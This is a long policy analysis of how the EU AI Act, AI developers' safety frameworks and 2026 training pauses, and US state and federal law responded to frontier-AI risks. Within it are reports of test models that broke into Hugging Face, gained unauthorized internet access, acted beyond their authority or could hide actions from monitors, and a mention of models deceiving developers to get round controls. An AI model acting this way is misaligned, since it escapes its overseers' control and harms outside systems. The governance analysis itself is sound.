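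Each year the Commission must also consider whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing. Its first *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out in May 2026 but drew on meetings with national governments a year earlier. Most of the governments at the relevant meeting saw no need for new bans, and many saw no need to change the high-risk list. This was reasonable, because the high-risk duties hadn't started and nobody had experience of how the list worked.

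One government suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the danger and marked it for monitoring. Two months after the report, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. The agent was in an internal test, so the suggested ban might not have covered it. But opinions from the spring of 2025 were a poor guide to what such agents could do by the time of the break-in.

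The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but this threshold is flexible. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the number as algorithms and hardware improve, though it doesn't seem to have done so. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model shouldn't be classified this way, and the Commission can designate a less heavily trained model that is just as capable. That power partly answers Reuel and Undheim's worry about better algorithms. But the Commission has to designate models one at a time, so it must know that a model exists and what it can do.

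The code of practice was the quickest of these tools. Independent experts drafted it with companies and other interested groups. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

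The code is soft law backed by a binding duty. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets that duty, so the code avoids the main weakness of the voluntary programmes that Marchant and Gutierrez compiled. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, and the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. That should make the code easier to revise.

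Sandboxes were supposed to provide evidence before the high-risk duties began. Every member state must have at least one, either its own or one shared with other states. The Omnibus moved the deadline for setting them up to August 2027, only four months before the first high-risk duties apply. But it also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, open an EU-wide sandbox, and it allows more companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox.

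### Why the standards were late

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it doesn't specify how to measure these qualities. European standards bodies are supposed to work that out. A company that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, which is much cheaper than devising its own tests and defending them to an inspector.

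In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because the request came a year before the Act became law, so the committees started work while legislators were still changing the text. Standards bodies also work by consensus among experts from many countries and companies, which is slow even for familiar products. Here they had to turn aims such as protecting fundamental rights into requirements engineers could test, with few earlier standards to copy.

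Other preparations were late too. In May 2026, governments were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Act's drafters foresaw that standards might be late, so Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver. But the specifications weren't ready either, and the Omnibus mentions their absence as one reason for postponing the duties.

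### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025), tied the new start date for the listed high-risk uses to the standards and other support whose absence had caused the delay. Duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and no later than 2 December 2027.

Members of the European Parliament wanted fixed dates instead, so that companies could plan. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that they adopted this position by 569 votes to 45. The final law set the start of the high-risk duties at 2 December 2027, the latest date the Commission's plan would have allowed. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for those duties.

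The process took just over eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. Ordinary legislation therefore changed the AI Act faster than most of the tools designed to change it, although an approaching deadline and a wide majority helped.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. In May 2025 most governments saw no need for new bans. Ten months later the Parliament voted for this one, and legislators cited the spread of such systems since the Act passed. The ban responded to evidence of harm, but it came through ordinary politics rather than the yearly review. It took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the guidelines on how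 to apply the ban were still a draft that day, so in this case at least, the EU didn't wait for guidance before putting a rule into effect.

### Unready standards and competitiveness

Supporters' official reason for the delay was that standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. In the European Union's text, legislators argue that starting on time would have raised compliance costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. This was a real problem, especially for small companies that can't afford to develop their own tests.

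The other reason was competitiveness. In a September 2024 report for the Commission on Europe's weak economic growth, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy and overlapping rules were holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act. The heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had already asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause covering high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but less than five months later it proposed one for high-risk systems.

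Legislators mention competitiveness in the Omnibus mainly as a reason to simplify the rules for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws. Several changes make more sense as relief for industry than as a response to late standards. For example, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the AI Act's main regime to the machinery safety law, which the Commission must update to give comparable protection.

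The Act sets the same requirements for everyone who sells in the EU, whether Mistral or an American or Chinese developer, which weakens the competitiveness argument. But European companies usually depend more on the European market, and small companies have fewer people to handle the paperwork. European manufacturers could also lose ground if they adopt useful AI later than their foreign rivals. These are good reasons to simplify the rules but weaker reasons to delay them, since companies still have to bear most of the cost when the rules take effect.

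Delaying the high-risk duties also has a lasting effect, because they don't apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless a system's design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. So a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may never have to meet requirements that would bind a rival launching in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the sixteen-month delay allows more products to qualify for the exemption, and companies have a reason to launch before the deadline.

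### The first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

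The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

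The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These may prove as useful as the formal requests, because a regulator with a small staff needs people inside companies to tell it where to look. At Boeing, for example, employees knew about the danger of MCAS years before the FAA did.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts doubt whether the Act applies to models still in testing, because it covers models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened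 with Hugging Face.

That interpretation may be challenged in court. Even if judges accept it, the Commission can act only after a model under test has escaped, which is late if the harm is irreversible.

No fine or finding of non-compliance seems to have become public by early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's defence, whereas California's DMV could simply suspend Cruise's permit. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its stronger powers against a large developer.

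### Can the Act respond to what it detects?

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) compares EU digital law to an immune system that detects pathogens but can't produce antibodies. He argues that regulators gather information, but nothing obliges them to change a rule when that information crosses some threshold. National authorities and expert bodies can advise, but only the Commission can start a revision of the AI Act. Yearly reviews are too slow for a technology that can change within weeks. Companies also submit their reports as ordinary documents, which officials can't analyse automatically.

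He overstates two points. He writes that the Commission "may" propose amendments when technology or risks change, and that it can add high-risk uses but not remove them. The wording in *Article 112* of the Act is "shall, if necessary", and Article 7(3) allows removals. The first correction makes little difference, because the Commission still decides what is necessary. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, any member government can propose an adjustment.

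The European Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" because the reviews start before all the duties do. Virkkunen told critics in October 2026 that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that a panel of sixty scientists advises her officials, Arab48 reports. The duties for the most capable models are also general. A developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they turn out to be, so the Commission can ask about rogue agents without first amending the law. This answers the complaint about slow reviews well, as long as the Act's categories still fit. The argument over models in testing suggests that one of them, the line between a model on the market and a model in the laboratory, may already fit poorly.

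The Omnibus also complicates Schrepel's claim that rewriting EU laws through the full legislative procedure takes years, since it took eight months. But two of its most important results were postponing duties and banning one very visible kind of abuse, and neither required the sort of early warning he has in mind. The 700 legislators might pay less attention to a danger that only specialists can see.

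### Adaptation or retreat?

The delay was a response to evidence about the state of the preparations. Nobody showed that AI used in hiring or policing was less harmful than legislators had believed in 2024. The high-risk duties had never applied, so they had produced none of the new facts that planned adaptation requires. Postponing a rule can still be sensible when the tools for following it don't exist.

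The other duties mostly stayed on schedule, which suggests the delay was not simply a retreat under pressure from industry. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, even though the companies' letter had asked to pause them. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over systems that developers build on their own models, including the right to enter business premises and impose daily penalties.

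On the other hand, a delay caused only by late standards should end when the standards are ready, as it would have under the Commission's first proposal. Under the final law, the duties for listed uses will not apply until December 2027, even if everything is in place by the end of 2026. Legislators had a respectable reason for wanting fixed dates, but they could have chosen an earlier one. Most plausibly, unready standards made some delay necessary, and worries about competitiveness made it easier to choose a long one.

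The delay also leaves less time to learn from the rules before the broad review of the Act's high-risk areas and supervision, which is still due by 2 August 2028. The duties for listed uses will have applied for eight months by then, and those for AI in regulated products will start that day. The reviewers will probably have to report, as the governments did in 2025, that it is too early to judge.

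Events in 2027 should make the motive clearer. If the standards are ready and legislators postpone the duties again, that will clearly look like a retreat. If the standards are still missing and the Commission issues its own specifications under Article 41 so that the duties can start on time, the first delay will look much more like adaptation. Results from the sandboxes could also show which listed uses cause harm, and the Commission could then lengthen or shorten the list for reasons related to the technology.

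## AI developers' own safety commitments and pauses, 2023 to 2026

The largest AI developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any government required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Under both, if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before continuing work. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer has to add strong protections against misuse before releasing it.

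This is a sensible way to prepare for a danger that may never arrive. The developer doesn't slow down for a capability that doesn't appear, and it chooses the safeguards before customers are waiting for a finished product. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also changes with the evidence, but a regulator sets that limit, whereas here the developer sets its own cap and decides when to raise it.

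Supporters also saw these policies as trial runs for regulation, because legislators can more easily require a practice that companies already follow. That hope was partly fulfilled. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it called level 3, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define level 4 first, including tests for early warning signs, and had not fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had the level 3 safeguards in place,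 which mattered more, but it had changed its promise about level 4 before that promise came due.

### What if a rival doesn't stop?

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. The October 2024 revision loosened this by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

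OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

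This argument has some merit, since one lab's restraint removes only part of a shared danger. But the two companies' clauses work differently. OpenAI's applies after a rival has released something dangerous, and it limits how far OpenAI may relax. Anthropic's applies whenever the race is close, which seems to be most of the time, since Amodei himself says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A pledge that binds only a clear leader may therefore not bind any developer.

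In exchange, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power since April 2026 to request a review and must approve the reviewers. The company revised the policy four more times by July. No regulator in the earlier cases updated a general framework so often, but a company can also weaken its own rules within weeks.

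### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and offered to help work out how. Five days later it released a new top model. Shortly before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in testing had got into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The table lists the main pauses that followed. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

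| Pause | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face break-in; hacking ability of its Astra model | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Anthropic said it had no need to slow down; Meta and xAI released models |
| Anthropic, summer | Its own test incidents | Several weeks, longer for some parts | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | OpenAI was also pausing, then restarted |
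| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | No fixed end | Public release planned for October | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; security and alignment work | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | OpenAI proposed shared limits; Google had just released its fourth Gemini 4 model |

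In its first pause, OpenAI acted on a conditional commitment. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

The framework had done less to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, so the strictest rules on development didn't apply. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach beyond the framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, not on what happens during development. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically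 On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. The framework had the same weakness as the EU's Act, which deals mainly with models on the market.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted its largest run, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Customers began to get access two days later, less than a month after the first warning.

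The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most had restarted but some still needed manual review. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

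By then people at both companies had backed an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "pacing" the milder term and notes that neither company was stopping. The letter gave the two rivals a common position but could not commit either to a date or a limit.

### A second pause and a shelved model

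In August OpenAI set a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within thirty minutes that a serious alert from its new monitoring system was a false alarm. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access. The system flagged the behaviour within fifteen minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an automatic stop had failed, which caused confusion.

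The resulting pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more, including OpenAI's own use of its best models with tools. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments, and they found several. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI judged its protections sufficient but admitted that future models might find other gaps.

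In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. This differs from a training pause, during which a company can keep selling its existing models, because an unreleased finished model brings in no revenue while competitors launch theirs.

### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident caused the delay. More than 100 technical staff, including several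 of the most senior capability researchers, were moving to safety and security work.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people some time to study a new model before it is used to build its successor. Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

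Two weeks is a short time to find a hidden fault in a model, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may be extended. The principle of waiting may matter more than the length of the wait, because it applies inside the company, before any customer has seen the model.

A third measure may have cost the company more in the short run. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays." But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing updates to its top models in recent months.

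Google did not visibly slow down. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a Google manager who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement." A day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's first essay on pacing by saying "Dario is right," but neither he nor xAI is known to have paused anything.

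### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators as a first step, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November.

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself explained much of the increase, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could not have worked this out from released products. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress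 as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

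These reviewers were better placed than the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX, because they worked for other organisations and published what they found. But the companies had invited them, and nothing suggests they could have stopped a training run. A company that disliked a report could presumably decline to invite the reviewers again. INPO's inspectors had more power over nuclear plants, since they could go to a utility's board and the utility's insurer could read their reports.

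### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Each of these pauses was one company's own decision. A joint agreement to pause would protect each company from falling behind the others, but in the United States it could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

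A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Authorities have also challenged agreements about the pace of technology. The Justice Department sued American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly agreeing to hold back smog-reducing equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

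Those carmakers were delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be delaying a product they consider dangerous, so a court might see the case differently. But customers would still get a better model later than under competition. An agreement to share incident reports or use common tests would be much easier to defend than one that fixed release dates or the size of training runs.

Companies have several ways to reduce the risk:

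- They can act separately. The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself and saying so in public, as long as it hasn't struck a deal with its rivals.
- They can lobby together for a law, since American courts protect joint petitions to government.
- They can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement and say whether it would sue, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.
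- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.
- Congress can pass a specific exemption, or impose a common rule that makes an agreement unnecessary.

Altman said in September that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before giving the public more assurance. That is true of audits and safety cases, but less true of slowing down, because a company acting alone can't be sure that anyone will follow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards.

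OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it normally keeps secret. It proposed using this measure, with other tests, to set thresholds that no company would cross without adequate safeguards. Publishing the figures is probably legally safer than exchanging them in private. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't check the numbers, and that the plan doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

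### Did rivals match each other's restraint?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, accepted outside evaluators, and published proposals for limiting capability on 30 November. A hopeful reading of these months is that caution spread. Amodei believes a Race to the Top works this way. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

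Companies matched each other's promises and forms of scrutiny much more readily than their delays. The evaluators fit his account well, since OpenAI copied a specific commitment within days. The pauses do not fit it well, because each company stopped after its own models had misbehaved, and both would probably have paused in the summer even if the other had done nothing. OpenAI halted its most capable models on 20 September. Two days later, and only ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google then released its Gemini 4 models while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

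### Was restraint only cheap?

The cynical reading is that companies held back only when doing so did little harm to their business. OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks but covered only the riskier training environments and outside hacking tests. Both companies kept selling their products throughout. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size.

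Other burdens were larger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that use continues after the pause ends. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

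Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best evidence against the cynical reading. On 26 October, the company told investors that it was putting off the work for more than a month. It kept waiting while Google released one model after another, the last of which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents. If Anthropic had been willing to wait only while its rivals stood still, it would have had good reason to start pretraining in November.

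These pauses don't show how the companies would behave if restraint seriously hurt their business. Most were for repairs and ended when the company decided the repairs were done. A harder test would be a pause of many months, with no agreed fix, while a rival takes the lead. No developer has yet gone through one, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy wouldn't require Anthropic to.

### Publicity, incumbents and the companies' answer

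Critics also said the pledges were advertising. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause just after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the call was genuine. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric, perfectly timed for the share sale, according to The Executive Brief. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about the criticism.

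Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the strongest case about the November delay, which Amodei announced eleven days after the shares began trading. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

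The same commentary contains a good reason to think the delay was real. In October, Anthropic had listed the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring serious legal penalties. A company can also do something that hurts its business and then advertise it. The complaint that outsiders can't check the dates is harder to answer, but embedded evaluators could check them if Anthropic let them publish the schedule.

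A second group of critics thinks the leading companies want rules that keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only frontier developers can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and shut out everyone else. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, suspects that such companies want to restrict models that anyone can download because those models threaten their profits. A rule that covers only frontier training poses little risk to a small firm that builds products on someone else's model, but more to a newcomer trying to reach the frontier or a developer that gives its models away.

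Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Altman says that letting one company or country accumulate too much power would be as unacceptable as losing control of AI, and that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Neither answer rules out self-interest. DuPont also expected to profit from the CFC limits it supported, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. But governments set them by treaty, and DuPont didn't decide for itself when it had complied.

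## United States AI law: disclosure, audits and a proposed waiting period

By early December 2026, several states had passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but Congress had not. Developers were already subject to the first of these state laws.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | When its duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | A published safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
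| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Disclosure and independent audits | Audits not yet required in early December 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Organisations that check AI developers | Designation and oversight by the state | Designation not yet begun in early December 2026 |

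California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if lives are in immediate danger. New York's version allows 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is very little for companies of this size, so the law relies mostly on publicity.

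Illinois and California went a little further in 2026. The Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, while California will designate and oversee the organisations that do such work (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California bills in September, and AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* calls them the first state framework for independent AI auditing. These laws give officials and the public more information but leave most decisions about training and release to the developer.

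Incident reports under state law may be incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also be reportable, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

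### Rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked three academic experts for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach.

The report accepts that the science of testing AI models is immature. Because legislators who wait for proof of harm might act too late, the report also counts modelling, simulation and the history of other technologies as evidence. It recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that help people find out what further rules they need. These include disclosure requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Officials should be able to change what a law's threshold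 measures as well as the number at which it is set.

SB 53 provides roughly half of planned adaptation. It produces new information, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. But only the legislature can change those definitions, and it is not required to. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's computing threshold without a new law.

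The approach has had mixed results so far. California moved from disclosure to audits within a year. But the incident that most changed the debate became known because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, not because a state law made OpenAI report it.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports Amodei's objection that the ban would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating a national policy. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

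The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the reply of EPIC, a privacy group, that neither a president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws. No court seems to have settled the question.

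Pressure on states has sometimes narrowed or stalled AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-line memo. The bill never came to a vote, but Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

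In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override most state AI laws. It wanted to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal AI regulator (Reyner, 2026, *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws*).

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, offers the states more in return. Sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits nationally, and bar states from adding their own requirements in those three areas. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the first draft limited the override to three years. Accounts of the later bill differ. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes the override as permanent, but Fiefia was still criticising a three-year provision in December, when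 he told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one national standard because states may define AI products differently and the cost of following conflicting rules falls hardest on small companies. This argument is good where the rules conflict, but it is less persuasive for frontier safety, where the laws cover few companies and the main state laws are similar.

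On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which a federal law would replace only weaker state laws. This seems better for now because it lets states keep experimenting while everyone is still learning. But deciding which law is weaker may be hard if, say, one requires faster reports and the other stricter audits.

### Fast action without a statute

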